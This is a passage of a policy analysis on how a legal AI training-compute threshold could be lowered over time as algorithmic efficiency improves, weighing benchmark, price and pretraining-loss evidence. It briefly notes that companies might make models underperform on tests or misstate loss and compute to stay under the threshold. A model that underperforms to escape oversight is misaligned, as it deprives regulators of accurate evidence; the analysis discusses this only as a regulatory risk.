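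growth of ln Y = γ × (growth of ln C + growth of ln A)

The constant γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. It is about 0.454, estimated from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Dividing the growth in the time horizon by γ gives the growth in effective compute, and subtracting the growth in training compute leaves the growth in efficiency. With rounded inputs, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year on a natural logarithmic scale. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, and subtracting 1.39 for a fourfold annual increase in training compute leaves 1.23, which is a factor of 3.4 a year.

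Their calculation gives about 3.5, with a 95% interval equivalent to 1.9 to 37. The upper end is so high because the result depends heavily on γ, just as the sixfold estimate depends on k. The team advise caution because γ comes from only two model families. They also had to infer Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured Llama less carefully than METR usually does. The calculation is a useful check because it uses a different measure of ability, but it has the same main weakness as the sixfold estimate.

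The other cross-check uses the price of running models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what each model cost to complete a benchmark. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked only at open models, which many companies can host and which should therefore sell at close to cost. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices then left a decline of about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

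The similarity to the pretraining rate is weak evidence for a training threshold, although that paper treats it as a sign that the two kinds of measurement agree. A developer can lower running costs by training a small model for much longer than usual. The same paper cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can yield a roughly tenfold saving each time the model runs. The price of an answer could therefore fall while training compute rose. The rate of price decline also varied with performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

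| Estimate | Annual factor | Range | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 6 | 1 to 50, across three families | 4.6 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, k from all models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 (95%) | 8.4 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct check | 10 (median) | 2 to 400, across ten bands | 3.6 |
| Scher, median | 16 | 2.1 to 30,000, across twelve levels | 3.0 |
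| Scher, weighted mean | 57 | Same twelve levels | 2.1 |
| Scher, forecast | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | 2.8 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 (95%) | 6.6 |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, prices | About 3 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) | About 7 |

The last row describes the cost of running a model, so it does not give a halving time for training compute.

### Benchmarks as a legal measure

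Benchmarks can show large differences in capability that don't appear in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

But a general index measures the dangers that concern legislators only indirectly. Of the 38 benchmarks in the 2025 study, Cybench tests hacking skills directly, but most of its scores were too low to reveal much about differences between models. None tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that users can apply the method to a selection of benchmarks, so a regulator could build an index from tests of dangerous abilities. This would require testing many models on overlapping sets of those benchmarks, including old and small models that developers have little reason to evaluate.

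Saturation is a smaller problem for measuring catch-up to a fixed capability than for tracking the frontier. To measure catch-up, a regulator needs a test that can tell whether a small new model has reached the chosen level, and a test can do this even if the newest frontier models all get nearly full marks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that measurement at the frontier is getting harder for abilities relevant to AI research. New, harder benchmarks help, but few models score well on them at first, which makes their estimated difficulty unreliable. A legislature that chose a very advanced capability as its reference point could therefore start with a poor measurement of it.

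The scale can also change. Epoch AI has to refit every score when it adds models or benchmarks, and it has already changed the index's statistical model. A law that referred to a particular score would have to name the version of the index, or define the capability by naming models that have it.

Training to the test could make progress look faster than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks for which AI companies had reported results with benchmarks for which they had not, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison used only 19 benchmarks and could easily miss an effect of this size. With k at 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to a doubling of training compute. If test preparation added that much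 in one year, it would double the measured annual factor.

Companies now benefit commercially from high benchmark scores. If the law tied the compute threshold to these scores, companies with models just below the threshold would have a reason to let those models underperform, which is the risk Heim and Koessler warned about. Regulators could reduce this risk by testing open models themselves.

The compute figures may be the weakest part of these estimates. Most companies keep them secret, so Epoch AI estimates them from hardware, training time or model size. Errors matter most in Scher's method, because it selects the lowest figure at each level, and an estimate that is much too low becomes a record. An early version of the analysis gave rates of around 200-fold a year, largely because of wrong figures for two models. Epoch AI's figures also mostly cover pretraining. Scher thinks later training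 added less than 10% to the compute used for most of these models, but acknowledges exceptions such as Grok 4.

Errors in the other direction affect the frontier estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Overestimating compute for recent models makes their methods look less efficient, so the estimated rate of progress is too low. If the compute figures for the newest models were three times too high and those for models two years older were correct, an apparent 6-fold gain per year would really be about 10-fold.

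Notification duties above a threshold would correct only some of these figures. Estimates of catch-up progress depend on models trained with less compute than the threshold, which developers would not have to report. A regulator using a catch-up rate would need a second, lower threshold above which developers only had to report their training compute. Otherwise it would have to rely on open models whose developers publish parameter and training token counts.

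## Gains made after pretraining

Pretraining loss does not reflect improvements developers make to a model after pretraining, so a drafter who starts from the eight-month pretraining estimate needs a separate figure for them. A benchmark-based rate already includes most of these improvements because they affect benchmark scores. The evidence for a separate figure consists mainly of one-time gains, which the indexing formula cannot use as a rate.

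### Techniques surveyed in 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to express these improvements in units of training compute. It uses published results for more than a dozen techniques, which it sorts into five kinds.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running the model (multiple) |
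|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, which learns to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | About 9 on some maths tests | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that has a model try, test and revise its answers | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 |
| Choosing among answers | A second model, the verifier, rates 100 attempts and picks one | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 |
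| Better fine-tuning data | Orca, a small model that imitates a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |

If a model trained with C operations scores as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ operations does without it, the gain is C′/C. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters and the verifier solved more maths problems than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26. For some techniques the team had to interpolate. In one case, 200 times more compute raised a score by 20 percentage points, while a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8. The gain was therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8.

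Most of the gains were more than 5-fold, and many were more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Heim and Koessler cite a 5- to 20-fold range, which Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives for only some of the techniques.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the gain from one technique could vary enormously between tests. They estimated that fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers, then taking its most common answer, gave a 12-fold gain on MMLU's science questions and a 1.2-million-fold gain on a harder maths test. They found some of these numbers implausible. A very large estimate may only mean that extra training compute does little for that task.

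The ratio C′/C measures the extra compute a developer would need without the technique, but indexing a threshold requires the compute a developer can save by using it while keeping performance the same. The two are equal only if the technique helps equally at every scale. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, helped larger models more.

### What reasoning models changed

The survey mostly covered models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which answered straight away unless a user prompted them to reason. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers have since built much of what the survey counted as an add-on into the model itself, so adding it again would improve performance little.

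Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI calls this a rough figure, based on limited data, and says the saving differs between benchmarks.

The survey's low figure for the compute used after pretraining is also out of date. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1, built on the same pretrained base, less than four weeks later. By Epoch AI's estimates, V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and R1 took 4.0 × 10^24, about 18% more. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning took between 10% and 100% as much compute as pretraining.

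R1 scored 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and V3 scored 133.1. This 6.6-point gap can be roughly converted into a gain in compute. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart on the index and 1.05 units apart on the scale in Ho, Denain and colleagues' paper, so 6.6 points is about 0.29 units. With the paper's average k of 0.168, R1's gain is equivalent to e^(0.29/0.168), or between five and six times as much compute. The k values from single model families give estimates from 4 to 11 times.

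### A fivefold gain as a step and as a rate

Suppose a threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and halves every eight months to allow for better pretraining. During the first year, developers adopt a new post-training technique with a gain of 5. The same capability now needs a fifth of the compute, so the threshold should fall by an extra factor of 5, once:

T(t) = (T0 / 5) × 2^(−t/h)

After that, the threshold should keep halving every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction per year. It would be a mistake to multiply that annual factor by 5 and lower the threshold 14-fold every year.

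| Time since the start | No allowance for the gain (FLOP) | Gain as one step (FLOP) | Gain as a yearly rate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^22 |

The two schedules agree after one year, so a review then would not reveal the error. After three years they differ by a factor of 25, and the mistaken threshold is about a ninth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

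Whether the schedule needs the step depends on when the legislature chose T0. The EU settled on 10^25 FLOP before reasoning models appeared, so a schedule meant to preserve the capability that figure represented would need the step to account for them. California enacted its threshold a year after they appeared, so T0 already includes the gain if legislators had that year's models in mind.

Gains from new post-training techniques would amount to a rate if the techniques arrived steadily, and some evidence suggests that they do. According to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, the developers of OLMoE, an open model, raised its average score on their post-training tests from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. DeepSeek's spring 2025 updates to V3 and R1 each added two to four points on Epoch AI's index.

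A rate of progress for gains made after pretraining would depend on how often new gains arrive and how much they overlap, which a list of individual gains doesn't show. Davidson and colleagues suspected that some techniques, such as taking the most common of many answers, had little room for improvement, while tool use and fine-tuning data had more. They also expected the combined gain from several techniques to be well below the product of the separate gains. In one coding system they examined, successive techniques raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.4%, and the last one added nothing.

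### The missing yearly estimate

Researchers could measure a yearly rate by applying the best post-training techniques from each of several years to the same base models and comparing the gains. Davidson and colleagues called for this kind of tracking in 2023, but as of 2026 nobody appears to have published a measured yearly rate.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes innovations outside training efficiency, including those made after initial training, as "less well-measured". *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, an unfinished write-up for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to project post-training gains but concluded that the data were insufficient without new experiments.

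The only yearly figure in circulation is Anthropic's "informal estimate" that post-training improvements contribute a factor of 3 a year, which appears in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and is quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Anthropic multiplied this by 2.8 for better algorithms and 4.2 for growth in training compute to get 35-fold progress a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse repeated the factor of 3 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) to arrive at more than 30-fold, so their paper adds no evidence for it.

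Neither total is a valid rate for an index, because both include growth in the compute developers buy. Without that growth, Anthropic's figures give 2.8 × 3, or a factor of 8.4 a year, a halving time of 3.9 months. The informal estimate of 3 accounts for more than half of that rate on a logarithmic scale.

### Counting the same gain twice

A pretraining rate can be multiplied by a post-training rate, if both are sound, because the two cover different stages, but multiplying a benchmark-based rate by a post-training rate counts some gains twice. Ho, Denain and colleagues derived their sixfold annual gain from the scores of finished models, so it already includes most of what developers gained from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Multiplying it by Anthropic's factor of 3 would give 18 a year and cut the halving time from 4.6 months to 2.9. After three years, the threshold would be 27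 times too low.

The mistake is easy to make because the same figure can appear in both kinds of estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says algorithmic efficiency has improved 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. That range matches the interval in the preprint on pretraining by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, so a post-training factor can be applied to a 6 from that range, but not to a 6 from the benchmark study.

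A one-time step can also be counted twice. Suppose researchers measure a sixfold annual gain over four years, and that period includes a single fivefold step from reasoning models. The total gain is 6^4, or 1,296. Without the step it is about 259, or about fourfold a year. A drafter who wants to show the step separately would first have to lower the annual factor from 6 to 4. Keeping the factor at 6 and adding no separate step gives the right total for those four years, but applying it to later years assumes the step will recur.

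Benchmark rates leave out some post-training gains. Researchers usually test a model with standard prompts and tools, so a more elaborate scaffold built a year after release will not affect the score. A regulator could reasonably make an allowance for post-training gains, but only for those the tests missed.

### Faster growth in capability scores since 2024

Post-training has probably also increased the speed of progress. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the best scores on its capability index between December 2021 and December 2025. The slope almost doubled on 8 April 2024, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, with a 90% interval for the speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times. The fit uses only 17 record-setting models, but it did better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion.

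The estimated date of the bend seems too early, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models five months later. Even Epoch AI's interval for the bend ends too early, in August 2024. This is probably because the method forces the two lines to meet. If scores jump suddenly, connected lines can follow the jump only by starting to rise before it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best on the capability index, METR's time horizons and a combined index of maths tests. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

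Epoch AI is cautious about naming a cause, because reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning and greater use of compute when answering all arrived within a few months of each other. The online post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also finds that models with and without step-by-step reasoning follow different trends, but raises the possibility that METR's method produced the break.

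A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results on this test, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, the three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Finding software flaws is probably similar, but planning laboratory work in biology may not be, so a legislature worried about pathogens should hesitate before adopting the faster trend.

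If reasoning methods caused the change, companies' scores should have jumped at different times, as each adopted the methods. The scores Epoch AI publishes broadly fit this pattern.

| Company | Earlier model | First reasoning model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024: 129.1 | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024: 133.1 | R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
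| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 141.8 | 7.5 |

Google is the exception, but its larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nine points more in March 2025 than Gemini 2.0 Pro did in February. Each comparison uses a single pair of models whose scores have wide uncertainty intervals, and some pairs differ in more than reasoning. Still, the comparisons suggest that the industry-wide trend looks gradual because it combines sudden gains by several companies. A threshold that follows the leading developer should have dropped in September 2024, and one that follows typical developers should not have dropped until the following spring.

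The jump doesn't explain the steeper line after it. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that part of this growth was temporary. Post-training budgets had started at about 1% of pretraining compute and, by one estimate, were growing tenfold every four months. At that pace post-training would match pretraining after eight months, and further growth would require a larger total budget. Epoch AI didn't expect the pace to last much more than a year. The index nonetheless stayed close to its 14-point line until at least June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5. Either other improvements took over or the limit came later than expected. A schedule that fixed the post-2024 rate for many years would depend on such improvements continuing.

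### Compute spent when a model runs

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer. A user can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by running it many times and choosing the best result. Davidson and colleagues give an example from AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. A model with 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem did better than one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, but the smaller one made up for this with 1,000 times as many attempts.

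Recent cases are closer to ordinary use. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that a new way of combining repeated answers let a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The paper adds that extra inference compute did little for earlier models, and that reinforcement learning made it worthwhile.

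Using more inference compute to raise scores has limits. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that the compute has to grow exponentially to keep scores rising steadily. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the most expensive version of OpenAI's o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would do the same work for $3. Generating many attempts helps most when someone can tell which one is right.

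A threshold on training compute does not account for any of these gains. The law covers a model if its training compute C exceeds T(t), regardless of how much inference compute is used. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can match one trained with 10^26 when a user runs it 1,000 times as often. Under a threshold of 10^25, the smaller model is exempt however anyone uses it. A faster schedule would eventually cover it, but would also cover every other model trained with the same amount of compute, including those that people only run with little inference compute. Changing h affects how much training compute a model needs to be covered, but cannot make coverage depend on how the model is used.

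Adding inference compute to the total would not help either, because one person's dangerous use of a model would barely change it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or roughly 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a four-millionth of the model's training compute.

Goemans and colleagues would therefore add rules for cloud providers, for companies as a whole and for the systems people build around models. For developers' tests of the model itself, they suggest asking what someone with given resources could get out of it in a given time. The answer is relevant to setting T0. If a well-funded user could raise a model's performance as much as training it with ten times the compute would, a cautious legislature could start the threshold ten times lower. This allowance would be another step, and the legislature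 would have to revisit it whenever methods for using inference compute improved.

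## Pretraining loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside researchers usually have to infer algorithmic progress at the leading AI companies from benchmark scores and rough estimates of training compute. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a more direct measurement, the pretraining loss of their own frontier models over several years. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. That could mean the compute threshold should also fall much faster, but a loss curve alone does not give a rate for the indexing formula.

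### The break in OpenAI's curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports results for 13 OpenAI base models, starting with GPT-3.5. Base models have finished pretraining but not post-training. OpenAI scored every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The results are in log-perplexity, another name for loss.

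Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to these results for METR. They left out an unreleased internal model that is also in OpenAI's chart. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. At these rates, log-perplexity fell more in the nine months from February to November 2026 than in the previous four years.

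The factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines. METR now gives a range of 4 to 10, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The individual models improved less steadily than the two lines suggest. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. The exception between them was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. Steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the chart as evidence that pretraining can still improve, which seems right for 2026.

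### From a loss trend to a halving time

Loss falls when a developer finds better methods or uses the same methods with more compute. OpenAI did not publish the compute behind its 13 models, so nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a company's loss follows the curve

L = E + R × G^(−α)

where E is the floor that loss can never go below, R is the gap between that floor and the company's loss at the start of the year, and G is the growth in its effective compute since then. Only the yearly fall of 0.156 in this example comes from METR's fit. The other values are invented: a starting loss of 0.70, a floor of 0.30 and an exponent α of 0.1. Over the year the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.244, so

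G = (0.40 / 0.244)^(1/0.1) ≈ 140

If the company used four times as much actual compute at the end of the year as at the start, its methods became 35 times as efficient (140/4), and the halving time was 2.3 months. If it used 20 times as much, they became 7 times as efficient, and the halving time was 4.3 months.

The floor matters as well. If it is 0.10 and the other values stay the same, G is only about 20.

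| Growth in actual compute over the year | Efficiency gain and halving time, floor at 0.30 | Efficiency gain and halving time, floor at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140-fold, 1.7 months | 20-fold, 2.8 months |
| 4-fold | 35-fold, 2.3 months | 5-fold, 5.1 months |
| 20-fold | 7-fold, 4.3 months | No gain, no halving |

Every cell is consistent with the same fall in loss, so a drafter could use the curve to defend any threshold from one that halves every seven weeks to one that stays fixed.

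A sevenfold increase in the slope does not mean that algorithmic progress became seven times as fast. On the curve with a floor of 0.30, a fall of 0.022 requires 1.8 times as much effective compute, while a fall of 0.156 from the same starting point requires 140 times as much, which is almost nine times the increase on a logarithmic scale. If actual compute also grew faster after February 2026, algorithmic progress could have sped up by much less than that.

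A regulator would need the training compute of each base model and a scaling curve for the same test text to replace the invented values. OpenAI could produce the curve by training models of several sizes with the same methods and testing them all on its held-out code. The regulator would also need the number of parameters and training tokens in each model. Patel and Han (2026) note in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than would minimize loss for the same compute, to make the models cheaper to run. A company that changed the ratio of training tokens to parameters would change its loss without using better methods or more compute.

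Another gap is that OpenAI's chart places models by release or evaluation date, although a company may hold a finished model back for months. If the improvements since February 2026 took twelve months instead of nine, the later slope would be a quarter lower.

Efficiency gains are easier to estimate from two models with equal loss, because comparing them requires no scaling curve. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are one such pair. If GPT-5.2's base model took a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute (an invented figure), the compute needed for that loss fell tenfold in 33 months, a halving time of about 10 months, even though the loss curve over those years would be almost flat. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are another pair, and their compute ratio would cover a period that includes the break. OpenAI could give outsiders two rough efficiency estimates by publishing the pretraining compute of these four models, although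 a change in how it split compute between model size and training text would distort both.

### Explanations for the speed-up

The curve may have broken because researchers are finding improvements faster, perhaps with help from AI. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. That forecast makes the explanation plausible, but the burst would come after the break. If research has permanently sped up, a schedule based on older data would lower the threshold too slowly.

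*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw, offers a more ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining problems fixed, the company could use the chips it had accumulated for a series of larger runs. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which left time for another run because the largest ones usually take three to four months.

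gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the data well. It accounts for the long flat stretch before 2026, and GPT-4.5 had already shown that a bigger OpenAI model could reach a much lower loss. It also has different consequences for a schedule. Delayed research should lower the threshold in a single step, and the larger runs should not lower it at all, so the 2026 slope would be too steep to use as a lasting rate.

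The two remaining explanations concern the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer pieces that are each harder to predict. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change.

Suppose the old tokenizer splits a passage of code into 250 tokens and the new one splits it into 230. If two models, one using each tokenizer, predict the passage equally well, with a total loss of 175, the average loss per token is 0.70 for the first model and 0.76 for the second. The second model looks worse by 0.06, which is nearly three years of progress at the pre-2026 rate. An uncorrected tokenizer change could therefore hide real progress between 2023 and 2024 and make the early slope too shallow. It could not have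 caused the steep fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens removes the problem.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Every model predicted the same code, so some of the chance variation from a small sample cancels out in comparisons between models. Bias is harder to rule out, because if OpenAI trained its newer models on more text that resembles its own code, their loss would fall by more on this test than on other text.

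These explanations can all be partly true. Only compute figures and a second test text, ideally not code, would show how much each contributed.

### No matching break in capability scores

If base models suddenly became much better, we would expect their finished versions to improve faster too. METR finds no such acceleration at the corresponding time in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or the METR Capability Index. METR built the latter for its own evaluations, and Kinniment and colleagues described it in November 2026.

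Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note on 5 December, Techkoll reports. They think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as the text a reasoning model writes while it works through a problem. Improving at this can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss barely changes. Both indexes allow flexible use of output tokens, so they record gains from both better prediction and better token use. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

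In a hypothetical example, a company gains 2 points on a capability index from pretraining and 12 from better use of output tokens in one year, then 10 and 4 the next. The score rises by 14 points both years, which makes a straight line, even though the gain from pretraining grows fivefold.

Past scores fit this idea reasonably well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by a pseudonymous writer on AI, separates the frontier trend by company and finds that the rate of capability growth roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's scores thus rose quickly while its pretraining loss was almost flat, and kept rising at about the same pace once loss began to fall.

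METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, and its notes receive less review than its research reports. Measuring how well a series of models uses output tokens while holding their base loss constant would test the hypothesis, but nobody has done this yet. The indexes may also be too imprecise to reveal a change within a few months.

A legal schedule tied to OpenAI's loss curve might have to lower the threshold several times faster from February 2026, while one tied to capability scores would not need to change then. If the law is meant to follow what finished models can do, the capability scores deserve more weight. The loss curve is still useful as a warning that the sources of progress have changed and that a rate measured before 2026 may not last.

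### Anthropic's curve and its objections to loss

Anthropic published its own pretraining loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster during 2026 than before, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test texts, so their loss levels and slopes are not directly comparable.

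The Anthropic data make gw's explanation somewhat more plausible for OpenAI. A company that kept improving its pretraining would have had less delayed progress to release at once, so its curve should bend less. But a general speed-up in research could also have affected both companies, and OpenAI's flat years could have made its bend look sharper.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, which at large scale greatly raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index but barely changed loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better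 ways to train.

The first problem can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have similar loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. With the conversion used earlier for DeepSeek's models, that 22-point gap corresponds to roughly 300 times as much training compute. This estimate is very rough, and using values of k from single model families gives anywhere from about 120 to 3,000 times. All of these figures are far above Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for reasoning techniques. Even if the true gain was only tenfold, a rate taken from pretraining loss would include almost none of it.

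### Limits on loss and thresholds on compute

Both companies discuss loss as a way to pace AI development, but neither proposes using it to index a compute threshold. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Kaplan mainly wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. Limits like Pachocki's would temporarily stop a company from training a better model, whereas an index would let companies keep training and only determine which models are subject to legal duties.

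*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) covers a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with lower loss than today's for at least a few months. They think this would be good, but less good than other ways of pacing development. They also list four challenges that Pachocki acknowledges: companies' loss figures are hard to compare, loss is detached from evaluations that people can act on, loss leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

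Some of these objections apply just as strongly to an index. Pretraining loss curves leave out post-training, so a drafter would have to allow for it separately, as with the academic regressions on pretraining loss. Loss is also only loosely linked to dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz's complaint that perplexity misses "at least half the picture" would be a reason not to use it as the only measure for either purpose.

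The unknown floor makes it hard to say how much a further reduction in loss would mean for a pacing limit. An index has a different problem, because the floor changes the conversion from loss to compute, as the table above shows. A regulator could largely avoid this second problem by comparing the compute of models with equal loss.

Differences between companies are less of a problem for an index than for a common limit, which requires comparable loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. An index needs only a halving time, which each company could calculate from its own models on a fixed text. Both halving times would be in months, so they could be compared even though the underlying losses could not. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the path of loss within one model family matters most at first.

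Kaplan's concern about waiting time mostly does not apply to an index, because an index does not make anyone wait. If the legal threshold covers only pretraining compute, companies have a reason to shift effort into reinforcement learning however the regulator chose the halving time. They have much less reason to do so if it covers all training compute.

Whether it faces a limit or an index, a company has an incentive to manipulate its new models' loss to appear higher. Under an index, a higher loss makes the company's progress look slower, which keeps the threshold higher. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z occurred, so its loss would understate its ability. They still consider loss harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe, because loss is a concrete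 number.

Indexing the threshold gives companies another opportunity to gain from misreporting compute. If a company overstates the compute used to train its newest model, its methods look less efficient and the measured halving time becomes longer, so the threshold falls more slowly. Companies normally have a reason not to overstate compute, because doing so brings a model closer to the threshold, but that reason doesn't apply to a model already well above it.

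Loss has several advantages as an official measure. It changes smoothly, does not saturate the way exams do, and takes little compute to calculate once a model exists. Lorica observes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that falling loss has accompanied gains in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural measure to track and to base limits on. These are good reasons to collect loss and compute figures every year, and to use loss to measure the pretraining part of the rate, with a separate measure for everything after pretraining.

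### Who could verify the figures

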